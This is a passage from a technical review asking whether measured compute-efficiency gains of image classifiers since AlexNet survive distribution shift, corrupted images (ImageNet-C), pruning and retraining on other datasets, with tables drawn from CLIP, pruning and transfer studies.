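The first term gives the same straight line for every classifier. The second moves a classifier off that line if its weights point in the direction of the change. With many dimensions this hardly ever happens by chance, so the last factor is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000.

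This argument fails if the direction of the change depends on the classifier. When someone picks images that a network misclassifies, as was done for ImageNet-A, the last factor can be large for that network and similar ones. It can also be large for a network that has trained on images like the new ones, and that network could lie well above the line. Real photographs are much more complicated than this model, so it can only suggest why real test sets behave as they do.

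The linear relation also fails on some natural data. In Camelyon17, networks must detect breast cancer in tissue samples, and the new images come from a hospital whose slides weren't used in training. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Artificial noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a weak relation, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

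In principle the relation can even reverse. Suppose that a network can use two clues to an object's identity. The object's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time on any images. The background gives it 90% of the time on the original images but only 10% of the time on the new ones. A network that uses the background for a share w of the images, and the shape for the rest, has these accuracies:

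acc_orig = 0.8 + 0.1w

acc_new = 0.8 − 0.7w

For each point the model gains on the original images, it loses seven on the new ones. More training of the same kind would not help, because it would increase w.

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks may be badly chosen if accuracy on the new images closely tracks ordinary accuracy. As the example suggests, a test can't reveal that a network depends on a misleading background if higher ordinary accuracy is always enough to do better on the new images. This objection limits how far the results for ObjectNet or ImageNet-V2 extend to other changes, but it doesn't affect the saving on those two sets.

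### Networks trained on web images

The largest departures above the line come from networks trained on large web collections, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. During training, it learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no ImageNet training.

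One version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. A constant drop of 0.35 probit units fits ordinary networks well and would predict about 50% for this model on ImageNet-V2. The difference of about 6 points is its effective robustness. On ImageNet-Sketch it scores 42.3%, while ordinary networks with a higher ImageNet accuracy of 68% score only about 14%.

CLIP differs from ordinary networks in many ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases when classifying, and the training objective. CLIP's developers had already found that varying its architecture and size did not affect its robustness.

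To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images and their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels. On most of the test sets, both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting their CLIP model from OpenAI's fully trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

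Fang and colleagues then kept the web images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this set lie above the ImageNet line. They trained an image network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it (continued training it on a narrower task) on the 1.7 million photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

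The other possible explanations did not account for CLIP's effective robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different phrases, any gain in effective robustness came from lower ImageNet accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the kind of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness.

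The evidence against captions and the training objective as sources of robustness is strong, because those experiments held the images fixed. The evidence against quantity is weaker, because it comes from experiments that shrank existing training sets, and Taori and colleagues point out that size might matter only beyond some threshold. But they also report that a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2. So quantity alone isn't enough, though it may help when combined with variety. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that training CLIP models on a mix of data sources produced robustness between the levels that each source gave alone. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

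### Had CLIP already seen similar images?

CLIP might score highly only because its training images resembled the test images, since a web collection of hundreds of millions of pictures will include sketches, paintings and oddly posed objects. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, the public web collection used to train the open version of CLIP, while only 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those that resembled nothing in it.

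To remove the advantage, they took a version of the collection reduced to about 200 million pictures and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they then deleted every web picture that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. This left the test images no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. The table gives top-1 accuracy after training from scratch on each collection.

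| Training images | Web pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures only | – | 62.1 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 72.6 |
| Web pictures and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 44.0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Same, without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Same, without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

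Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points to 44.8%, about 30 points above the 14% expected of an ordinary network. Close matches therefore explain roughly 15% of CLIP's original advantage on sketches.

The reply is convincing about near-copies, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any. The procedure removes sketches of dogs that closely match a test sketch of a dog, but leaves many other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they don't claim to measure performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of image, which would require a reliable way to find and remove every sketch. They suggest that CLIP may combine what it learns from photographs of dogs with what it learns from sketches of cats.

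Their table also shows a weakness of effective robustness as a measure for such networks. Adding ImageNet's training images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered its ObjectNet accuracy by 0.8. Its effective robustness on ObjectNet therefore fell a good deal, although its accuracy there barely changed. Part of CLIP's distance above the line comes from not being trained on ImageNet. CLIP's 31.4% on ImageNet-A is similarly hard to compare with the near-chance scores of ordinary networks with equal ImageNet accuracy, because the test consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and a network with different training data will make different mistakes.

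### The efficiency factor under each kind of change

ObjectNet offers the best basis for a rough estimate of how much the efficiency factor could change. With an r² of 0.95, 5% of the variation is scatter around the line. The ordinary networks' ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of about six points, so the scatter is equivalent to about 1.4 points of ImageNet accuracy for one network and two points for the difference between two. If EfficientNet-b0 were gaining three points per epoch when it overtook AlexNet, a two-point disadvantage would lower the factor from 44 to about 38, and a two-point advantage would raise it to about 53. On ImageNet-V2, the scatter in the difference between two networks is only about half a point.

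| Kind of change | Likely effect on the factor of 44 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New poses and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | Mostly preserved, perhaps 38 to 53 | ImageNet accuracy predicts scores well |
| Drawings and renditions (ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R) | Roughly preserved for ordinary training, but could be reduced or enlarged | Scores follow a trend, but training methods can shift them by 10 or 20 points |
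| Selection through captions (LAIONet) | Probably preserved, with weaker evidence | The ranking is stable |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A) | Undefined | AlexNet scores near chance, which takes no training to match |
| Slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | Undefined | Equally accurate networks differ by up to 45 points |
| A change that makes a useful clue misleading | Reduced, or undefined if the newer network never catches up | Higher original accuracy can mean lower accuracy on the new images |

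The estimate for sketches is less certain than the one for ObjectNet because AlexNet's score on sketches must be very low. Ordinary networks with 68% ImageNet accuracy get about 14% of sketches right, and AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy is only 56.5%. When sketch scores are this low, a difference of a point or two between AlexNet and EfficientNet could correspond to a large difference in ImageNet accuracy, and so in the amount of training.

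Training on web data can enlarge or reverse a measured saving, depending on the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP for 32 epochs on about 200 million web pictures, processing 6.4 billion images in total, about 55 times as many as a 90-epoch run on ImageNet. This is a very inefficient way to reach the model's 62% accuracy on ImageNet, but its 49% on ImageNet-Sketch is far above what ordinary networks with similar ImageNet accuracy achieve. The 44-fold estimate isn't affected because OpenAI's efficiency ranking admitted only vision networks trained on ImageNet alone, but anyone extending the estimate to models like CLIP would have to decide which test images count.

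## Do networks and training methods built to be cheap lose more?

Some do lose more accuracy, mostly on images with added noise. SqueezeNet kept nearly all of its saving over AlexNet on ImageNet-V2 but was less accurate than AlexNet on artificially damaged photographs. Networks with most of their weights removed are unusually sensitive to noise. But some networks that need more computation lose as much accuracy as SqueezeNet, and most of the evidence is about the computation needed to run a network, not to train it.

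### Photographs with noise, blur and fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test on damaged images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise, such as the speckle in photographs taken in low light, and four are kinds of blur. Four more imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the last four are altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Networks should not train on these corruptions, so the test measures how well they handle unfamiliar damage. It can't detect adaptive overfitting to the validation set, because it uses the same photographs and labels that researchers have always tuned on.

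Some corruptions hide the object more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's error by AlexNet's. For corruption c, with top-1 error E(s,c) at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error averages this over the 15 corruptions and expresses it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A network can score well simply by being more accurate on all images. The relative version therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing:

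relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5 × E(clean)] / [the same for AlexNet]

The first three columns of figures below are their published scores. The last two, calculated from those scores, are average accuracy over all 75 corrupted versions and the drop from clean accuracy on the probit scale.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Relative error | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Probit drop |
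|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 0.97 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 17.9 | 1.13 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 26.2 | 1.13 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 29.8 | 1.13 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 35.5 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 33.1 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 39.0 | 0.99 |

SqueezeNet's designers aimed for AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the weights. They succeeded on clean photographs, where SqueezeNet is 1.7 points ahead, but on corrupted ones it is about 3 points behind. It beats AlexNet on fog, brightness and contrast, ties on two kinds of blur, and loses on the other ten corruptions. Its largest loss by far is on JPEG compression, where its error is about 81% against AlexNet's 61%. Without JPEG compression, its mean corruption error would be 102 instead of 104,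 still slightly worse than AlexNet's.

SqueezeNet is also less stable under very small changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of nearly identical frames from each photograph and counted how often a network's top prediction changed. SqueezeNet's changed about 13% more often than AlexNet's, while ResNet-50's changed 42% less often than AlexNet's.

SqueezeNet reached AlexNet's clean accuracy with 3.6 times less training compute. But even the fully trained SqueezeNet falls short of AlexNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C, so there is no compute saving for that target.

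SqueezeNet's low compute requirements may not explain its drop in accuracy. VGG-11 needed more training compute than AlexNet, and VGG-19 is even larger, yet both lose as much accuracy as SqueezeNet on the probit scale. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, reduced VGG-19's drop from 1.13 to 1.02, so design details can matter as much as size.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

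Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall. They also suggest that robustness may have declined, since every later network in the table has a relative error above AlexNet's 100.

The relative score is measured in percentage points, so it is unreliable for comparing networks with very different accuracies. ResNet-50 loses 37 points on average and AlexNet loses 35, but ResNet-50 starts almost 20 points higher. On the probit scale their losses are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.97. This supports the conclusion that robustness barely changed, but not the suggestion that it declined. The VGG networks did become less robust on the probit scale.

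Some later designs handle corrupted images better than ResNet. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4 against 76.7). ResNeXt-50, a modified ResNet, has a clean error of 22.9% and a mean corruption error of 68.2. Larger versions of both designs did even better, and Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute some of the gain to size.

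Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether small networks might be more robust because they are simpler. They judged two versions of CondenseNet, a relative of DenseNet that prunes some of its connections to reduce computation, to be slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy. One version had a clean error of 26.3% and a mean corruption error of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned version had 28.9% and 84.6.

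How much less robust the CondenseNets are depends on which network they are compared with. Interpolating between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 gives a mean corruption error of about 79.7 for a ResNet as accurate as the first CondenseNet, and about 83.0 for one as accurate as the second. Each CondenseNet's gap to the matching ResNet is equivalent to about one point of clean accuracy, which is about the size of MobileNet's shortfall on ImageNet-V2. The gap is larger against DenseNet-121, which has only 0.7 points less clean error than the first CondenseNet but a mean corruption error more than 7 points lower.

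### What pruning removes

Engineers often compress a network to run it on a phone or other small device. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, so that suitable hardware can skip them. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 gradually while training it on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance. Removing half the weights lowered top-1 accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%.

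The losses were uneven across classes. After allowing for the overall change in accuracy, accuracy changed significantly in 170 of the 1,000 classes at 50% pruning and in 637 at 90%. Quantization did less damage, affecting 119 classes with one kind of 8-bit storage and 144 with another. A 5% significance threshold applied to 1,000 classes flags about 50 even if nothing has changed, so the 58 classes for 16-bit storage and the 68 for 30% pruning are weak evidence of any effect.

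Hooker and colleagues also counted the validation images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning there were 5,136, about a tenth of the validation set. Storing the weights in 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but produced 2,019 such images, so perhaps 2,000 of the 5,136 were borderline images whose most common answer could differ between any two groups of networks.

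Many of the images affected by pruning are hard for people too. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the unaffected ones. Several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the unaffected ones, while 44% and 9%, respectively, required a choice between closely related classes. Some of what pruning removes may therefore be knowledge of ImageNet's labelling conventions.

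Hooker and colleagues then tested the pruned networks on ImageNet-C and concluded that pruning greatly increases sensitivity to corruption. The table below shows their accuracies for some of the 12 corruptions they report, and the last column is calculated from those accuracies.

| Corruption | Accuracy before pruning (%) | Accuracy with 90% of weights removed (%) | Loss (probit units) |
|---|---|---|---|
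| None | 76.7 | 72.6 | 0.13 |
| Brightness | 69.5 | 64.1 | 0.15 |
| JPEG compression | 65.8 | 60.6 | 0.14 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.15 |
| Contrast | 42.3 | 38.0 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 32.9 | 0.33 |
| Shot noise | 43.8 | 30.8 | 0.35 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 25.3 | 0.47 |

The extra loss from pruning is almost entirely confined to noise. On the nine other corruptions, pruning lowers accuracy by 0.10 to 0.15 probit units, about the same as on clean images, so the pruned network does roughly as well as expected from its lower clean accuracy. On the three kinds of noise, the drop is two to four times as large. The pattern is the same but weaker at 70% pruning.

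Hooker and colleagues also report a 60% relative loss in accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, and results this close to chance are weak evidence about robustness.

### How much of the saving survives

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured how image corruption affects the saving from pruning. It defines a network's prune potential as the largest share of weights that can be removed while accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the original network's, and compares prune potential on ordinary and corrupted test images.

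For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the prune potential, or the share of weights that could be removed, was 85.8% on clean images and averaged 63.6% on corrupted ones. To handle corrupted images, the network would have to keep 36% of its weights instead of 14%, making it 2.7 times smaller rather than 7 times. Removing whole filters speeds up a network more on ordinary hardware than removing scattered weights does, but only about 14% of this network could be removed that way on either kind of image.

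The effect varied widely between networks. On CIFAR-10, Liebenwein and colleagues could remove 98% of the weights from both a VGG-16 and an unusually wide ResNet when they tested on clean images. On corrupted images, they could remove 81% from the VGG-16 and 96% from the wide ResNet. ResNet-101, the larger of their two ImageNet networks, showed little extra loss on corrupted images as they pruned it further.

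These reductions in prune potential make the underlying losses of accuracy look larger than they are. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, heavy pruning raised error on corrupted images by only about two or three points more than on clean ones. With a tolerance of half a point, a loss of that size rules out much of the pruning. The factor of 44 is similarly sensitive to small changes in AlexNet's score.

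When Liebenwein and colleagues mixed nine kinds of corruption into the training data, the small ResNet regained much of its prune potential on the kinds they had left out. However, both groups included noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so the test corruptions were still fairly familiar. They suspect that prune potential would fall further on a substantially different kind of corruption.

### Compressed networks that became more robust

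Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found that some pruned networks handle corrupted images better than the originals. They compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10. The two traditional methods, including the gradual pruning that Hooker and colleagues used, reduced robustness, while the other four usually increased it.

Two of the successful methods use rewinding. They train the network fully, remove 20% of its remaining weights, return the learning rate to an early point in its schedule, and train again. One of them also resets the surviving weights to their early values. After 13 rounds, about 95% of the weights are gone. The other two methods start with a large network of random weights and, without adjusting them, search for a subset of connections that classifies images well.

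An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 95.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.7% on corrupted ones. With 95% of its weights removed by the simpler rewinding method, it scored 95.7% and 75.6%. Training the unpruned network with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, raised its score on corrupted images much more, to 89.2%.

To find out why rewinding worked, Diffenderfer and colleagues added its features one at a time to a traditional pruning method, always removing 95% of the weights. With longer retraining after a single round of pruning, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9%. Rewinding the learning rate raised it to 72.6%. Spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%, a larger gain than from rewinding alone.

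That doesn't fully explain the conflict with *Lost in Pruning*, because Liebenwein and colleagues also pruned in rounds and restarted the learning-rate schedule each time. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the starting network, since pruning does more harm when a network has little capacity to spare. The results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet fit this explanation. A ResNet-18 probably has ample capacity for CIFAR-10's ten classes but much less to spare for ImageNet's thousand. Diffenderfer and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes, so the gains may not carry over to ImageNet.

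The rewinding methods make a network cheaper to run by making it much more expensive to train. If the first training run takes T epochs and each of n later rounds rewinds to epoch r, the total is

(n + 1) × T − n × r

With T = 160, r = 12 and n = 13, the total is 2,084 epochs, 13 times the original training run. If the hardware could skip every removed weight, each round would take less arithmetic than the last, but the total arithmetic would still be about 4.5 times that of the original run.

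### Better training recipes

Training procedures also affect how efficient a design appears. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (*ResNet strikes back*, 2021) retrained the plain ResNet-50 with newer optimisation and data augmentation methods. The retrained network reached 80.4% top-1 accuracy on the validation images without extra data, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-C results and 78.3% for the much larger ResNet-152 in the ImageNet-V2 study.

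Again, this saves computation when the network is run. The retrained ResNet-50 needs no more arithmetic per image than the old one, but Wightman and colleagues describe their training procedure as more demanding. Retraining also complicates comparisons between designs. The DeiT paper reports 80.1% for EfficientNet-B2, well above the usual ResNet-50 but slightly below the retrained one. Part of EfficientNet's advantage over older designs may therefore come from its training, although a newer procedure might improve EfficientNet too.

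*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reduces this problem in its comparison of 326 public networks on several qualities besides accuracy. To judge a design choice such as the training method, it averages results only over networks available in every version being compared. The ImageNet-C results for SqueezeNet, VGG and ResNet have no such control, so differences in training may explain some of the gaps between these networks.

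A training recipe tuned on the validation images could also overfit to them. But a gain of 4.3 points is too large to be mainly overfitting, since it is more than Feldman and colleagues gained by deliberately overfitting to the validation set.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) uses ImageNet-V2 to check for overfitting more directly. It proposes extra fine-tuning to correct a mismatch between the image resolutions used in training and testing. On ImageNet-V2, this fine-tuning neither increased nor reduced overfitting. The paper reasons that networks with similar ImageNet accuracy should also have similar ImageNet-V2 accuracy. By that standard, it describes EfficientNet as overfitted, but still "very competitive" on the new images.

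That principle is too strict for small gaps, because two models with the same design can differ by more than the small EfficientNets' shortfall on ImageNet-V2. Any overfitting in EfficientNet probably has little effect on its efficiency gain.

### What this means for training compute

The factor of 44 compares the compute needed to train networks that weren't compressed afterwards, so pruning and quantization have little direct bearing on it. The fast-trained networks that Coleman and colleagues tested are more relevant, but they didn't test them on corrupted photographs.

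None of these corruption studies tested EfficientNet-b0, but the ImageNet-C results suggest a plausible range for it. If it resembles the ResNets, it loses about as much as AlexNet on the probit scale, and the factor on corrupted images stays near 44. If it resembles SqueezeNet, it loses about 0.16 units more than AlexNet and would need roughly 63% top-1 accuracy on clean images, instead of 56.5%, to match AlexNet on corrupted ones. That would take two more epochs at three points per epoch, the cautious pace assumed for the other test sets, and would lower the factor to about 30.

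The first case seems more likely, because EfficientNet uses shortcut connections and batch normalisation, like ResNet. But it also filters each channel separately, as MobileNet does, and no result here isolates the effect of that design on noisy images. The epoch-by-epoch test proposed for ImageNet-V2 would also settle the question on ImageNet-C. The sampling error would be less than half as large, because each corruption is applied to all 50,000 validation images.

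## Do methods tuned on ImageNet work as well on other data?

Methods developed on ImageNet carry over well to other photographs from the web, but less reliably to practical tasks such as grading eye disease. Most of the failures involve networks already far more accurate than AlexNet, so they cast more doubt on later improvements in accuracy than on the 44-fold gain in efficiency.

### Why retraining is a separate test

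A trained network is the product of a method and a dataset. Tests on sketches or unusual poses keep the ImageNet-trained weights and change only the test images. A network can fail such a test because it never saw a sketch, even if its design would learn sketches as quickly as any other design. Retraining keeps the method and replaces the data:

new test images: train on ImageNet, then test on other images

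retraining: train on another dataset, then test on held-back images from that dataset

Only the second procedure tests external validity, meaning whether the method is general. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from ImageNet to other classification problems an extrapolation inference. They argue that it needs its own evidence, beyond the statistical conditions that justify predictions about new images of the same kind.

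To retrain a network on new data, researchers can freeze the weights learned on ImageNet and train only a new final layer, fine-tune all the weights, or start again from random weights. Only the last method trains without ImageNet images. The first two, known as transfer learning, are much more common because they need fewer labelled images.

### Progress on other web photographs

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image classification datasets. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets was 0.99 with frozen networks and 0.96 with fine-tuning.

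Results for frozen networks depended heavily on how the networks were trained on ImageNet. Several common techniques for preventing overfitting raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. On two small datasets with closely related classes, starting from ImageNet weights helped little. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that ImageNet architectures generalise well, but that the features learned from ImageNet are less general than earlier work had suggested.

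Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a stricter test in *ImageNot* by training every network from scratch on data chosen to be unlike ImageNet. Their dataset also has 1,000 classes with 1,000 training images each, but they excluded every ImageNet class. They picked images from a web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions of the class names, using a language model that had not been trained on ImageNet. Nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

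The first version of the study compared six networks and the revised version compares nine, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. To avoid biasing the results towards the known ranking, Salaudeen and Hardt started from each network's published ImageNet settings and changed them only if the network failed to train. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The relative gains matched too. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's and plotted the ImageNot ratios against the ImageNet ones. The slope was 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99. Accuracy rose from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, a relative increase of roughly 50% on both.

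This agreement depends on using ratios. The gain is 28 percentage points on ImageNet and 20 on ImageNot, or 0.86 and 0.51 on the probit scale. Ratios are the right measure if wrong labels are the main reason for ImageNot's lower scores. If 30% of ImageNet's test labels were random, AlexNet would score about 40% and the best network about 60%, almost exactly the ImageNot figures. If ImageNot's pictures are also harder to recognise, ratios are less justified and later networks may have lost part of their advantage. The ranking is the same whichever measure is used.

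Of the nine networks, MobileNet V3 is the one relevant to compute. It beat VGG-19 on both datasets, and an earlier MobileNet needed 27 times fewer steps per image than VGG-16. MobileNet V3 trained for 600 epochs, against 90 for VGG-19. If it needs at least 27 times less compute per image than VGG-19, its full training run would still take at least four times less compute. But Salaudeen and Hardt did not measure how much compute each network needed to reach a fixed ImageNot score, so their study doesn't give an efficiency factor.

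### Six practical datasets

Both studies used images from the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six datasets collected for practical purposes: identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, grading diabetic eye disease, locating proteins in microscope images, detecting melanoma, diagnosing cassava leaf disease and classifying land use from satellite images.

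They fine-tuned 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%. For each network and dataset, they searched over 60 combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), optimiser and schedule, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the new task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, among the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. The other columns show selected scores on each task's own measure, scaled from 0 to 100.

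| Task | Slope above 70% | AlexNet | VGG-16 with batch normalisation | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet V2 | EfficientNet-b0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.11 | 63.59 | 75.93 | 73.96 | 69.27 | 71.02 |
| Eye disease | 0.01 | 88.35 | 92.87 | 92.15 | 92.02 | 91.95 |
| Proteins | 0.29 | 38.46 | 67.91 | 67.18 | 62.02 | 69.42 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 92.83 | 95.31 | 95.24 | 94.18 | 94.56 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.02 | 82.58 | 88.45 | 87.75 | 87.33 | 87.63 |
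| Satellite images | 0.00 | 97.93 | 98.93 | 99.19 | 98.91 | 98.80 |

The slope is below 0.05 on three of the six datasets, not four as Fang and colleagues state. Their table rounds the melanoma slope to 0.05, and refitting the line to their published scores gives about 0.056. The correction changes little, since ten extra points on ImageNet would still bring only about half a point on melanoma.

The two steepest slopes depend on a few networks. Three of the 14 are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. They did badly on proteins, and the weakest of them, DeiT-tiny, also did badly on camera traps. Refitting without the transformers gives slopes of about −0.01 for camera traps and 0.12 for proteins. These lower slopes are more relevant because the 44-fold estimate covers only convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks with ImageNet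 accuracy above 70%, higher ImageNet accuracy brought little or no improvement on at least five of the six tasks.

### Had the tasks reached their ceiling?

A flat slope may just mean that the task is easy. Almost any modern network classifies handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, so a better ImageNet network has little room to improve on that task. This probably explains the satellite result, where most networks scored above 99%.

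Fang and colleagues tested this explanation on an eye disease grading task from a Kaggle competition. The competition scores entries by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the clinicians' grades beyond what chance would produce and penalises large errors much more than small ones. A perfect score is 1, and the winning entry scored 0.936 on the final test data.

The researchers submitted their own networks to the same competition. Stronger data augmentation, which varies the rotation and colour of the training images, raised ResNet-50's best score from 0.867 to 0.900. With larger images and extra training data as well, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896. ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 are both more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

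Scores on the task could therefore have been higher, but better ImageNet architectures did not raise them. The check is convincing for eye disease, though it covers only three architectures. The flat slope in the main experiment is less precise than it looks, because the scores come from just 732 images.

Training techniques showed a similar pattern. Pretraining ResNet-50 with AugMix raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5% but lowered its camera-trap accuracy from 72.0% to 71.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. A different augmentation method raised both accuracies.

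### Five hundred designs of equal cost

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested many more designs. They generated 500 convolutional networks by randomly varying the depth, width and two other features of each stage. All needed roughly the same arithmetic per image. They trained every network from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then compared how the designs ranked.

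A rank correlation of 1 means that the designs rank in the same order on both datasets, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the order reverses. The last column below compares each dataset with the version of ImageNet, full or reduced, that is closest to it in number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With the closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects from a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
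| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average correlation with ImageNet performance was 0.19. Three datasets had negative correlations, so Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing architectures by ImageNet performance would be worse than choosing at random for those tasks. The result on the concrete dataset is not very informative, because nearly every network solved that task.

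The number of classes explains part of the disagreement. When the researchers reduced ImageNet to 100 classes, the ranking hardly changed, but with two classes it was almost unrelated to the ranking on all 1,000. To rule out the smaller number of images as the cause, they also tested all 1,000 classes with only ten images each, and the effect was much smaller. Matching the number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51.

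The best network depth also varied by dataset. The best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. Deeper networks made more errors even on their training images, so overfitting can't explain why shallower ones did better on those three datasets. The deeper networks may have been harder to train with the study's basic procedure. Longer training changed the rankings little in the cases Tuggener and colleagues checked.

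These results are a warning about architecture search, but they are less informative about the efficiency gain. The 500 designs used almost the same compute per image, so the study measured how well ImageNet works for choosing among them. It didn't compare an old design with a new one that uses less compute.

### The same accuracy for less compute

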